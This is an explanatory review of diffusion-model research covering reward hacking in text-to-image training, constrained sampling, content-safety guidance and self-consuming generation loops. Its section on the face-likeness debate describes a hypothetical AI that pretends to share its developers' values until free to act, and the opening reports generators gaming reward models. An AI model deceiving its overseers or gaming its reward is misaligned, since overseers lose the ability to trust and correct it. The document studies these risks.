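Reward hacking has remained common as reward models have improved. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined many reward settings and found that models consistently reached high scores with unrealistic images full of visible artefacts. It also describes an earlier hypothesis that methods using the reward's gradient are especially vulnerable, since the gradient points directly to whatever raises the score. Reinforcement learning doesn't use that gradient, but the paper's results show that it is vulnerable too.

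Applying a divergence penalty selectively can limit its drawbacks. In *GARDO* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for legible text improved the text score but made the images worse. Penalising every sample protects quality, but it also slows learning and makes the model less likely to find good images that the original model rarely produced. *GARDO* therefore penalises only the samples for which the reward is most uncertain. This seems to suit the problem, because a reward model's errors are most likely on images unlike those it was trained on. However, the method depends on recognising those images, and a reward model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

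Another approach is to optimise several rewards together. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* does this to reduce hacking, on the reasoning that a shortcut that raises one reward often lowers another. The protection is incomplete if the reward models share a weakness, such as giving higher scores to saturated colours.

Comparing these remedies at equal reward is fairer. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trains several methods to an Aesthetic Score close to 6.0, then compares them on other measures of quality. Its own method, SGPO, came first or second on every measure. SGPO largely resisted reward hacking while Aesthetic Score was below 7, but later in training quality declined slightly. The paper describes some over-optimisation at that stage as inevitable. *PAST* (2026), which adds rewards for exploration during the intermediate denoising steps, reports less hacking but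 calls the general problem unresolved.

These results suggest stopping before the reward reaches its maximum. When to stop depends on the reward model, so a developer has to watch measures that training does not optimise. Human ratings are the most useful of these, because another automatic score may have the same faults.

### Searching for rare images

Researchers sometimes want a generator to move away from typical images. In 2022, Vikash Sehwag and colleagues guided a diffusion model towards low-density parts of the data to produce unusual but realistic images. Guiding it towards low density alone would not keep the images realistic, because images of random pixels have lower density than any photograph, so they also guided samples to stay near the data manifold.

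The two forces together distinguish rare images from impossible ones. Noise penalties and divergence penalties make this distinction less clearly, because both discourage departures from what the original model usually produces. However, the second force relies on recognising realistic images where training examples are scarce, so it is least reliable for the images the method most needs it to assess.

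### The dispute over maximally face-like images

People debating the risks of advanced AI also discuss the difference between drawing an image at random and searching for the highest-scoring one. Some argue that AI poses an existential risk because systems trained to have human values will learn slightly different ones, and even a small difference could be disastrous. In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the second claim with examples of missing values. For example, a system that cared about everything people value except avoiding boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one pleasant moment.

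Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that the match does not have to be perfect. People's values also differ, so a system whose values fell within that range would be no worse than letting another person decide. The size of the error matters, and Grace used pictures of faces to argue that it may be small. A face without a nose doesn't look human, but face generators rarely leave out the nose. Eight unselected examples from a website of generated faces all looked normal. Grace argued that a system that learned human values as well as generators have learned faces might act on them better than a person would.

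Grace allowed for an important exception: a system might learn some other goal and pretend to share its developers' values until it was free to act. Its real goal could then be almost anything, and the size of ordinary learning errors would be no evidence about it.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the realistic faces were the wrong test. The better test, he argued, is whether the image the system rates most face-like, of all possible images, looks human. The objection assumes that a powerful AI would search for the outcome its learned values rated highest instead of sampling typical human choices, and that this search would find errors that never appear in ordinary samples.

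The highest-scoring image may look wrong. For example, an ideal face detector would give almost every clear photograph of a face a probability close to 1, so small errors in a real detector would decide which image came first. The search can also reach images unlike any in the detector's training data, where the errors may be much larger. If "most face-like" instead means the image with the highest probability density, that image can be just as untypical, like the uniformly grey picture in the discussion of the typical shell.

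The researcher Ege Erdil made a related point about error rates. If a website shows one distorted face in a million, nobody is harmed, and its developers can correct the model. A powerful AI system might make one mistake that nobody could reverse, so good average performance would not be enough. Ronny Fernandez, who found Grace's argument more persuasive than Erdil did, added that people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly by looking at it, but can't judge a complex plan so easily. Training might then favour plans that look good to people over plans that are good.

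Defenders of the comparison replied that modern image generators, such as diffusion models, draw from a learned distribution rather than maximising face-likeness. Training a larger model makes the samples more realistic. A planning system could likewise generate plausible plans and favour those with good predicted results. On this view, searching for the highest output of a fixed detector is a misuse that engineers already know to avoid. They could also keep retraining the detector as the generator improves.

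The critics answered that a system that only imitates human choices has limited use, since it would not find plans that people could never have thought of. They argued that going further requires some optimisation. The defenders also disputed this, arguing that a model could learn from simulated outcomes instead of human examples. They accepted that giving the detector too much weight produces bizarre images, and that the same change makes generated plans higher-scoring but less realistic.

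### Evidence from noise optimisation

The experiments with noise support one part of the critics' case. The same diffusion model can produce good images when it samples normally and bad ones when a program searches its noise for a high reward, so replacing a GAN with a diffusion model does not remove the problem. GANs behave similarly. StyleGAN generated the faces on the website that Grace used, but it also produced distorted faces when PULSE's search moved too freely.

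The white duck is weaker evidence against Grace than it may seem. Brightness is an exact formula, so the search had no learning error to exploit. The reward left out the requirement that the duck be black, much as Yudkowsky's example leaves out boredom. Grace claimed that learning from many examples avoids such omissions.

Reward models trained on human judgements are a fairer test, because they approximate something people value. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, optimising them caused less damage than optimising brightness. But the missing fly and the unrealistic images in later studies show that a learned reward can also fail when a search optimises it hard enough. These reward models are much simpler than human values, and most score only a single image, so their failures don't show how large the errors in a more capable system would be.

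None of these experiments searched for the most face-like image. They also stopped after a limited number of steps, so they don't show what the true maximum looks like. The experiments can't show whether future AI systems will mostly sample or mostly optimise, because that depends on how engineers build them.

A quantilizer is an intermediate design that chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a person might take. If it uses the top 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, a limit similar to the one for best-of-N. Erdil objected that some ordinary human actions are dangerous, such as building an AI that maximises without restraint. The limit also reduces what the search can achieve. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, best-of-N raised Aesthetic Score much less than gradient ascent did, even with twice the computing time.

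## Enforcing explicit rules inside Stable Diffusion

A reward search tries to maximize a score, but many engineering tasks set a rule that an image either satisfies or breaks. For example, a materials scientist may want pictures of a porous material in which exactly 30% of the area is empty. The training data do not define this kind of rule. Many training images may break it, and sometimes all of them do.

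If a diffusion model works directly on pixels, the sampler can enforce an explicit rule during generation. In 2024, Jacob Christopher and colleagues introduced projected diffusion models, which move the noisy image to the nearest one that obeys the rule after every sampling step. Stable Diffusion can't use this method because its sampler works on autoencoder latents, while the rule applies to pixels. The decoder that turns latents into pixels is a nonlinear network, so even a simple condition on pixels becomes a condition on latents that nobody can write down. *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (Zampini, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to enforce pixel rules during sampling without retraining the denoising network or the decoder.

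### Correcting a latent through the decoder

The method adds a correction to each sampling step. Let z′ be the latent after an ordinary step and D the decoder. Let g measure how far an image is from obeying the rule, with zero for an image that obeys it. The program looks for the latent z that minimises

g(D(z)) + (1 / (2ρ)) · ‖D(z) − D(z′)‖²

The first term penalises breaking the rule, and the second keeps the corrected image close to the one the sampler had reached. The number ρ sets the balance between them. This is a proximal step, which becomes a projection if g is infinite for every image that breaks the rule.

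The program approaches the minimum gradually. It decodes the latent, measures the violation and works out how each pixel should change. The chain rule then turns this into a change in the latent:

gradient for the latent = Jᵀ · (gradient for the pixels)

Here J is the decoder's Jacobian, which measures how much each pixel changes with each latent number. The program moves the latent a little, decodes it again and repeats until the violation is below a tolerance. Then the sampler takes its next denoising step.

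Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, and the rule requires exactly two dark pixels (values below zero). Only one is dark. The number of dark pixels has no useful gradient, because a small change in a pixel usually leaves the count the same. The program therefore minimises the squared distance to the nearest image that obeys the rule. It finds that image by ranking the pixels and darkening the one that needs the smallest change, here from 0.1 to, say, −0.01.

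The program can't set that pixel directly. Suppose raising one latent number by 1 changes the four pixels by −0.2, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.1. The slope of the squared distance is then 2 × 0.11 × (−0.5) = −0.11. With a step size of 1, the latent number rises by 0.11 and the third pixel falls from 0.1 to 0.045. Each further step halves the remaining gap, and after four steps the pixel is −0.003, so the image obeys the rule. The other pixels have moved to about 0.76, 0.42 and −0.28, because the latent number affects all four.

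Other methods measure the violation on the denoised estimate, which requires backpropagating through the denoising network as well. *Fast constrained sampling in pre-trained diffusion models* (2025) describes such methods as much slower and more memory-intensive than ordinary generation. Zampini and colleagues avoid this backpropagation by decoding the noisy latent directly. But the decoder was trained on clean latents, so it produces a poor image early in sampling, and the violation measured on that image may have little relation to the final image.

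They also tried two simpler corrections. One decoded the latent, projected the image and encoded it again. The other trained a network to correct latents, following Engel and colleagues' work on learned latent constraints. Both produced images far from the training data, so the researchers left these methods out of the main comparison.

### Porous materials

The first experiment used microscope images of a porous material, cut into patches of 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged to 1,024 by 1,024. Dark pixels, those with values below zero, count as pores, so an image with 30% porosity has about 314,573 of them. The dataset contains few images with high porosity, and often none at the requested level.

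The table compares the method with a Stable Diffusion model that receives the porosity in its prompt and with projection in pixel space. An image fails if its porosity differs from the target by more than 10%.

| Method | Images that fail | FID | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porosity in the prompt | 68.4% | 10.8 | 10 seconds |
| Projection of pixels | 0% | 30.7 | Not reported |
| Correction through the decoder | 0% | 13.5 | 50 seconds |

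Both methods of enforcing the rule succeeded every time. Pixel projection's much higher FID is probably due more to its weaker generator, which works without an autoencoder, than to the projection. The prompted model has the best FID, but images with an unusual porosity should differ from most of the training set, which raises FID.

Zampini and colleagues also compared pore sizes with those in real images. At 30% porosity, the squared error was 0.47 with the correction and 1.58 with the prompt alone. At 50%, the errors were 0.12 and 0.31, respectively. Part of this gain may follow from the rule itself, because an image with too many or too few pores is likely to also have the wrong pore sizes.

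### Structures that a simulator has to check

Some rules have no formula. In the second experiment, the model designed small lattice-like structures that should deform in a prescribed way under pressure. Predicting the deformation requires a physics simulator, Abaqus, which provides no gradient.

The program therefore estimates a gradient by making slight random changes to the image. Noise optimisation does the same for rewards without a gradient, but it changes the noise instead. Each round runs the simulator on ten variants, so it can explore at most ten directions in an image with a very large number of pixels. A caption in the paper's appendix describes a cruder search that keeps the variant closest to the target.

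After five rounds, the mean squared error relative to the target curve was 1.4, compared with 7.1 for a Stable Diffusion model with the target in its prompt and 6.4 for an earlier video diffusion method by Jan-Hendrik Bastek and Dennis Kochmann. Only 5% of the shapes were physically invalid, compared with 55% for the Stable Diffusion model and 20% for the earlier method.

The corrected model had an advantage because it could use the simulator up to 50 times per structure during generation. A fairer comparison would let the other models generate 50 structures each and keep the best. The corrected model also did much worse on a target outside the range of the training data. In the example shown, its error was 78.3, compared with 1.2 on a target within the range. On the same out-of-range target, the video model's error was 99.6 and the prompted model's was 127.3.

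The running time is unclear. Zampini and colleagues give 30 seconds per round, or about 2.5 minutes in total, but they also list 30 seconds for a single simulation. At that speed, 50 simulations would take 25 minutes if they ran one after another.

### A cartoon character the model may not draw

In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of Mickey Mouse and Jerry from *Tom and Jerry*, then treated Mickey as a protected character the model must not generate. Jerry is also under copyright, so the experiment tests whether the method can follow a rule, not whether its output would be lawful. Pictures of Mickey are well inside the model's training distribution, so the better the model has learned its data, the more reliably it will draw him.

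A classifier trained on the same 8,000 images identifies which mouse a picture shows. If it assigns a high probability to Mickey early in sampling, the program changes the latent so that the classifier's internal features move towards the average for Jerry. The later sampling steps run without correction.

Mickey appeared in 33% of the images from a model conditioned against drawing him, in 29% with pixel projection, and in 10% with the correction. The FID scores were 61.2, 75.3 and 65.1, respectively. The correction raised the time per image from 10 to 65 seconds.

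The remaining 10% is about what one would expect, since the classifier was right on a little over 87% of pictures held back from training. Zampini and colleagues describe this as a statistical guarantee within the classifier's confidence. But the 87% figure applies to ordinary pictures, while the correction searches for pictures that the classifier will accept. The experiments on noise optimisation show how such a search can find a network's mistakes. The classifier also distinguishes only two characters, so it is unreliable on a picture that resembles neither.

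### What the guarantees assume

The paper offers three guarantees. The first concerns the distance between the decoded image and the set of images that obey the rule, measured just before each correction:

new distance² ≤ (1 − 2βγ) · old distance² + γ²G²

Here γ is the size of the sampling step and G is an upper limit on the length of the score. The number β depends on the shape of the allowed set and is smaller if the decoder can change quickly. With a constant step size, the bound on the squared distance settles at γG²/(2β), so small steps guarantee a small violation, but not zero violation.

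This result requires the allowed set to be smooth enough that every image near it has a single nearest point in the set. It also requires a limit on how fast the decoder's output changes as the latent changes. Neural decoders have such a limit, but it may be so high that the bound is useless. A more serious problem is that the decoder may be unable to produce any image that obeys the rule, or the gradient may not lead to one. In the four-pixel example, if the latent number had no effect on the third pixel, the slope would be zero and the correction would stop with the rule still broken.

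The second guarantee is exact, but it comes from a separate step after the latent corrections. Once the last latent is decoded, the program can project the finished image onto the allowed set. The paper states this guarantee for convex sets, in which the average of any two allowed images is also allowed, and it wrongly treats the porosity rule as convex. The two-pixel images (−1, 1) and (1, −1) each have one dark pixel, but their average, (0, 0), has none. The guarantee still holds for porosity, because ranking the pixels shows which ones to change. However, this final projection ensures only the right number of dark pixels. The earlier corrections keep the image realistic by leaving the projection little to change.

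The third guarantee limits how far each step can move the samples from the training data: the KL divergence from the data distribution rises by at most γG² per step. The proof assumes that all the training data obey the rule, but this assumption fails for porosity levels missing from the dataset. Sampling also starts from noise, which is already far from the data, so a limit on the increase at each step doesn't show that the finished images are close to the data.

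Zampini and colleagues also changed how they describe the correction. In the first version, they wrote that it is not in general a projection of the latent, because the nearest allowed image may not come from the nearest allowed latent. In the published version, they call it a projection, assuming that the latent space is smooth.

### Constraints during training

With the correction, sampling took 5 to 6.5 times as long in the two experiments with complete timings. If the rule is known in advance, developers can instead build it into training. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, do this for rules about the whole distribution, such as how often a group should appear. Let q be the distribution of the training data, q₁ the distribution of an underrepresented group and p the distribution the model learns. Training minimises

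KL[q ‖ p] subject to KL[q₁ ‖ p] ≤ b

where b is a limit that the developer chooses. The best solution is a mixture of the two distributions:

p = (q + λ · q₁) / (1 + λ)

The weight λ starts at zero. The program trains the model, measures its error on the group, raises λ if the error is above the limit b, and trains again. If q and q₁ have no images in common and the group makes up a share s of the model's output, KL[q₁ ‖ p] equals −ln s, so setting b to ln 4 ensures a share of at least one quarter.

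Khalafi and colleagues made three digits rare in a dataset of handwritten digits and three classes rare in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also used a dataset of celebrity faces in which 58% are labelled female. On all three, the constrained model generated the rarer groups more often. FID fell from 15.9 to 13.4 for digits, from 19.6 to 11.6 for faces and, with a latent diffusion model, from 36.0 to 27.3 for ImageNet. If the reference images were evenly balanced, part of this improvement would come from the corrected proportions rather than better images.

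This kind of constraint can't enforce a ban. The mixture still contains some of q however large λ becomes, so any image that occurred in the original data remains possible. The constraint also can't guarantee that any individual image follows the rule. Each new rule requires new training, but sampling takes no longer than usual.

The theory is also of limited practical use. Khalafi and colleagues bound the gap between the trained model and the ideal mixture, but one term of the bound scales as d²/√T, where d is the number of pixels and T the number of noise steps. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, T would have to exceed 10¹¹ for that term to fall below 1, ignoring unknown constants. The gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at realistic sizes.

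*Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) adjusts the weights during sampling instead, so they can change as soon as samples violate a constraint. This is closer to Zampini and colleagues' approach, although the weights still come from the same kind of constrained optimisation.

### Thickening the data, then projecting

Some rules are exact equations that every training image satisfies. In astronomy, for example, the total brightness of an image may be known. The data then lie on a surface with no thickness, and the score near that surface grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, which makes the last sampling steps unstable.

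Keegan and Ruthotto (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling*, avoid this by changing the data. They add Gaussian noise to each training image, but only at right angles to the surface. They then train an ordinary model on the noisy data and move each generated image to the nearest point on the surface.

Suppose two pixels must add up to 1, and a training image is (0.3, 0.7). Noise at right angles to the surface of images that satisfy this rule changes both pixels equally, so it might give (0.35, 0.75). Projection subtracts 0.05 from each pixel and recovers the original exactly. Noise in every direction would also move the image along the surface, and projection can't undo that.

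For any linear rule, therefore, thickening and projecting leave the distribution unchanged. For curved surfaces, the difference in probability for any set of images is at most

C₁ · exp(−C₂ · r² / σ²)

where σ is the strength of the noise and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The length r must be smaller than the surface's reach, the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. A sphere of radius 1 has a reach of 1, and in a test on such a sphere the results worsened as σ approached 1. Both results assume that the model learns the thickened distribution perfectly.

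In the image experiment, the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit had to sum to 100. The projection shifts every pixel by the same amount. The table compares four methods, each trained on 10,000 images. The FID column uses features from a network trained for these digits and lists scores in millionths. Class mismatch measures how much the mix of digits differs from the real mix.

| Method | Coverage of real images | FID | Class mismatch | Sampling time |
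|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened data, one final projection | 0.877 | 15.1 | 0.073 | 39 seconds |
| Ordinary data, one final projection | 0.895 | 7.4 | 0.087 | 39 seconds |
| Projection at every sampling step | 0.846 | 22.2 | 0.087 | 78 seconds |
| Penalty for violations during training | 0.471 | 166.5 | 0.217 | 39 seconds |

Thickening gave the best mix of digits, but ordinary training with one final projection had half the FID and slightly better coverage, so the simplest method did about as well as any for this rule. Projecting once instead of at every step saves more time when projection is hard to compute. For protein fragments, whose bond lengths and angles are fixed, sampling took 5.6 seconds with thickened data and a single projection, and 270 seconds with projection at every step.

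These savings do not carry over directly to Stable Diffusion. The method needs a known, smooth equation in the space where the model works, and in latent diffusion that equation would include the decoder. Even in pixel space, the method can't handle the porosity rule, because a count of dark pixels has no slope and so defines no direction at right angles. *ManifoldCache* (Pandey, Chowdary and Lall, 2026) notes that large sampling steps can carry samples off such a surface, so faster sampling may also leave the final projection with more to correct.

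### Forbidden images that resemble the training data

Rules about offensive or harmful content are hard to enforce because the model often breaks them by imitating its data accurately. Stable Diffusion learned from billions of captioned images collected from the web, including pornography and violence. For *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues searched that collection for the 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found that 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for similar phrases about 50 countries.

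They then generated 100 images for each country from the same kind of phrase. More than 75% of the images for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35%. The prompts did not request nudity, so many users would consider these images both breaches of a content rule and poor answers to the request. But the images closely resemble the training data, so a constraint that kept samples nearer to the data would not remove them.

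The remedy adds a third noise prediction to the two that classifier-free guidance already uses, without a prompt (u) and with the user's prompt (c). The third (s) comes from a fixed text that lists unwanted content such as violence, nudity and cruelty. The sampler combines them as

u + w · (c − u − k · (s − u))

where w is the guidance scale. The method calculates k separately for every number in the latent. It is zero where c − s is above a small threshold, and elsewhere it is the size of c − s times a large constant, with a cap of 1.

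Suppose for one number in the latent, u is 0, c is 0.2, s is 0.5 and w is 7.5. Ordinary guidance gives 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5. Because c − s is −0.3, below the threshold, k reaches its cap of 1 and the result becomes 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −2.25, which moves the sampler away from the unwanted content.

The test depends on the sign of c − s, so it can miss numbers that need correcting. If c were −0.2 and s were −0.5, the prompt would lead towards the unwanted content just as before, but c − s would be 0.3 and the method would do nothing. The strongest of the four settings raises the threshold to 1, so it corrects nearly every number.

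Two further adjustments limit damage to the rest of the picture. The three milder settings leave the first 7 to 15 steps uncorrected so that the layout can form, and every setting except the weakest carries over part of the correction from earlier steps. Schramowski and colleagues found that when the images involved nudity, the medium setting tended to add something like a bikini, while the stronger ones added progressively more clothing.

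### Rates before and after

To test the method, the researchers collected 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, using 26 search terms related to unwanted content. Only 1.5% of the prompts were themselves toxic according to an automatic rating, so a filter for offensive words would have missed most of them. The researchers generated ten images for each prompt, and two classifiers flagged the inappropriate ones. The table gives the percentage of flagged images for four of the seven categories and for all prompts. The "negative prompt" column shows a simpler remedy, replacing the empty prompt in ordinary guidance with the list of unwanted content.

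| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Negative prompt | Medium | Strong | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 18 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Sexual content | 35 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Shocking images | 52 | 28 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
| All prompts | 39 | 18 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

The maximum setting cut the overall rate by about three quarters. The medium setting did no better than a negative prompt, so its main advantage is that it changes less of the picture.

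Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers, which are strict, wrongly flag harmless images about as often as they flag images made with the maximum setting, so most of the remaining 9% may be false alarms. False alarms also inflate the starting rate. If the classifiers flag 9% of harmless images and miss no harmful ones, the true rate for Stable Diffusion was about 33%, and the strong setting reduced it to about 4%.

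On ordinary captions, FID rose from 14.43 without the method to 18.76 at its maximum setting. People judged the corrected images better or equal in quality in about 63% of comparisons, and worse in the other 37%. The paper reports this as a slight preference for the corrected images, but the 63% includes ties, so it doesn't establish a preference.

In the test with countries, the strong setting reduced the rate of nudity for Japan to 12.0% and the average to 9.25%. Countries with higher rates before the correction still tended to have higher rates afterwards (rank correlation 0.52), so the method reduced the nudity without entirely removing the association that produced it.

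### Removing the content from the data instead

Safe Latent Diffusion works only because the model has learned what it should avoid. If the training data contained no examples of violence, the network could not predict how the word "violence" changes a picture, and the sampler would have no direction to steer away from. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such images from the training data.

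The alternative is to filter forbidden images out of the training data so that they are no longer in distribution. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this with sexual images. That model still produced nudity more often than version 1.4 did with Safe Latent Diffusion, and combining filtering with Safe Latent Diffusion reduced nudity the most. The two models also have different text encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. But the benefit of combining the two methods suggests that a filtered model still represents the unwanted content well enough for steering to help.

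Later work tries to change less of the picture or to act before sampling begins. *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (2024) reconstructs latents in a way meant to preserve the image's context. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) rewrites the prompt. But harmless wording often produced unwanted images in tests by Schramowski and colleagues, so a rewriter has to anticipate what the generator will draw. People can defeat steering of this kind, and *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes defences for diffusion models in general as still at an early stage.

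## Generators fed their own outputs

Errors can build up when generated images are fed back into image generators. This can happen in training, if each new model learns partly from images made by earlier ones. LAION-5B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, already contains images from older systems such as StyleGAN and DALL-E, so a model trained on it learns partly from their errors. It can also happen without any training, when a user passes one picture repeatedly through the same model, for example by requesting ten edits in a row. In that case errors build up in the picture while the model stays the same.

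### Retraining with and without real data

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of models in which each generation learned from images produced by earlier generations. They used StyleGAN2 with 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model with 60,000 handwritten digits. They compared three of these training loops, which differ in how much real data each new model receives.

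| Loop | Training data for each new model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No real data | Generated images only | FID rose and recall fell; precision also fell unless sampling favoured typical images |
| Fixed real data | The original images plus generated ones | The same changes, but slower |
| Fresh real data | New real images plus generated ones | FID settled at a level that did not depend on the first model |

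Without real data, a faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger with each generation. The handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth.

The results changed when the researchers biased the sampling towards typical images, using truncation for StyleGAN2 and guidance for the diffusion model. They express the bias as a number λ, where 1 means no bias and, for the diffusion model, λ is 1 divided by the guidance scale. At λ = 0.8, a scale of only 1.25, the digits stayed legible through ten generations, but the model ended up producing nearly identical images of each digit.

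A single Gaussian shows why variety disappears. Suppose a program fits a Gaussian to n numbers, draws n new numbers from it with the variance multiplied by λ, fits a new Gaussian to those, and continues. The variance follows

new variance = λ · (old variance) · (a random factor that averages 1)

Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero even without bias (λ = 1). The factor that multiplies the variance in each generation then averages 1, but a percentage fall outweighs an equal percentage rise. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. With 100 numbers per generation and no bias, the variance typically falls by about 1% each time, to about 36% after 100 generations. With λ = 0.8, it falls to about 10% after 10 generations. The mean also wanders from its true value, because the average of each finite sample is slightly off. Bias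 limits this wandering, since a narrower distribution gives more consistent averages, so it preserves quality but reduces variety.

The researchers conclude that including a fixed set of real images in the training data only delays the decline. In their experiment with faces, the pool of generated images grew by 70,000 each generation while the real set stayed the same size, so by the sixth generation only one training image in six was real. The growing pool does not explain the decline, because the digit models also got worse when half of their training images were real throughout, and they declined more slowly when the generated images came from all earlier models instead of only the latest one.

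Later work suggests that the decline can level off. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), Quentin Bertrand and colleagues found that a loop with fixed real data need not collapse if the share of generated images is low enough. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes such loops as settling at a level worse than the first model's. Experiments of around ten generations can't easily distinguish a slow collapse from a decline that will stop.

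When training also includes fresh real data, generated images can even help, because they carry some information from earlier real images that are no longer in the training set. In simulations with Gaussians, a moderate number of generated samples improved the final fit, but too many made it worse when sampling was biased. Almost all practical image generators use biased sampling.

### Gaps that fill up

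Aithal and colleagues used the loop without real data to track the samples that fall between modes. They trained a diffusion model on their grid of 25 Gaussians, drew 100,000 points from it, trained the next model on those points, and repeated the process. By generation 20, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one. Each new model was trained on the previous model's stray points as if they were real data, so it learned a higher density between the clusters and generated more points there.

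Alemohammad and colleagues ran a similar loop on a 25-cluster grid but fitted a mixture of Gaussians instead of training a neural network. Their loop lost clusters gradually, over as many as 2,000 generations. A mixture of Gaussians can represent separate clusters exactly, so its errors come only from finite sampling. The diffusion model's overly smooth score therefore seems to do damage much faster than sampling error does. The comparison is rough, though, because the two experiments may have used different numbers of points.

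Images followed the same pattern as the grid. When Aithal and colleagues retrained the model on its own images, the share with a repeated shape rose from about 5%, in what they describe as exponential growth. The growth can't stay exponential, since the share can't exceed 100%.

Before each round of training, they then tried generating more samples than they needed and using their variance test to discard the most suspect ones. They compared this with discarding samples at random, and the variance filter did better on the grid, the shapes and handwritten digits. For the digits, they produced 65,000 images per generation and kept 60,000, so the filter could remove at most 7.7%. FID still worsened from one generation to the next, but more slowly than with random removal.

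### A filter that reversed the trend

Bhosale and colleagues obtained a better result with pictures of four playing cards. They trained a model on 90,000 images, generated 15,000 more, and discarded every picture that broke the rules for cards. They added the rest to the training set, trained a new model from scratch, and repeated the procedure. The share of invalid pictures fell from 7.98% in the first round to 3.66%, 2.74%, 1.82%, 1.19% and finally 1.07%. The last two figures are about 178 and 160 pictures out of 15,000, a difference small enough to be chance, so the improvement may have been levelling off.

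A short calculation shows how a filter changes such a loop. Suppose a model trained on clean data produces 5% bad images, and any bad images in its training set reappear in its output at 1.2 times their share. The growth factor of 1.2 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. If s is the bad share of the training set, the next model's error rate is

5% + 1.2 · s

Without a filter, s is simply the previous model's error rate. A filter that catches a fraction c of the bad images and wrongly removes a fraction f of the good ones reduces an error rate e to

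s = (1 − c) · e / ((1 − c) · e + (1 − f) · (1 − e))

The table uses the rates that Aithal and colleagues measured for their variance test. For shapes, c is 95% and f is 5%; for hands, c is 80% and f is 19%.

| Generation | No filter | Filter with the rates for hands | Filter with the rates for shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 7.0% | 5.4% |
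| 4 | 26.8% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 37.2% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| 6 | 49.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% |

Even the weaker filter stops the growth. Random removal has no effect, because c and f are then equal and s stays at e. But a perfect filter would only hold the error rate at 5%, the rate the model produces from clean data. Filtering alone therefore can't explain why the rate for cards fell.

The other likely cause is the growing supply of valid examples. By the sixth round, the training set contained about 72,000 generated pictures and the original 90,000. More data reduces errors in these models. When Bhosale and colleagues cut the shapes dataset to a quarter of its size, the ordinary pixel model's error rate rose from 29.50% to 89.74%. The checking program also adds information that the model lacks, because it can recognise a valid combination of cards that never appeared in the original images.

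The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed. It had no comparison loop with unfiltered pictures and none with the same number of extra real ones. The researchers also trained all the models with their own term for sharpening the score. They didn't report whether the pictures became less varied over the six rounds, which a validity check would not prevent.

The method depends on a reliable test of validity. The card checker matches each symbol against a standard template and made no mistakes on the real images. No comparable program exists for hands or for photographs in general. The variance test is easier to apply, but it relies on the model's instability, which may not last. If enough six-fingered hands pass the filter, they become a mode in the next model's training data. That model may then generate them stably, and the variance test would miss them, although a fixed rule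 about fingers would still reject them.

### Pictures and captions

The second kind of loop leaves the model unchanged. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator SDXL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. SDXL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They started from 100 prompts, chosen to differ as much as possible, and ran each for 100 rounds at seven levels of randomness in LLaVA's wording.

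One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to a grand library without the politics, and finally to a luxurious red room. Across the 700 runs, the same few subjects kept appearing in the final pictures. The researchers call these images "visual elevator music", and they include stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night.

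They report 12 motifs, and the pictures clearly show repeated subjects, but the exact number depends on the method. They grouped the final descriptions with k-means, which always divides data into as many groups as the user requests, and chose 12 because adding more groups improved the fit only slightly. The same method gave between 14 and 20 groups when they analysed each level of randomness separately.

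The convergence also appeared with other models. Hintze and colleagues combined four image generators with four captioning models and ran each pair 40 times. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, compared with 0.2% for the choice of generator. This may be partly because a short caption leaves out most of a picture, so the generator fills in the rest with whatever is common in its training data.

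Guidance may also contribute, since strong guidance reduces variety each time it is applied. The researchers varied the randomness of the captions but kept SDXL's guidance scale at 7.5, so the experiment can't separate the effect of guidance from that of narrow captions. Hintze attributes the convergence largely to the training data, saying in Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer...* that the common denominator of the images is "what we take pictures of". In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes kept one motif for several hundred rounds and then switched to another equally generic one.

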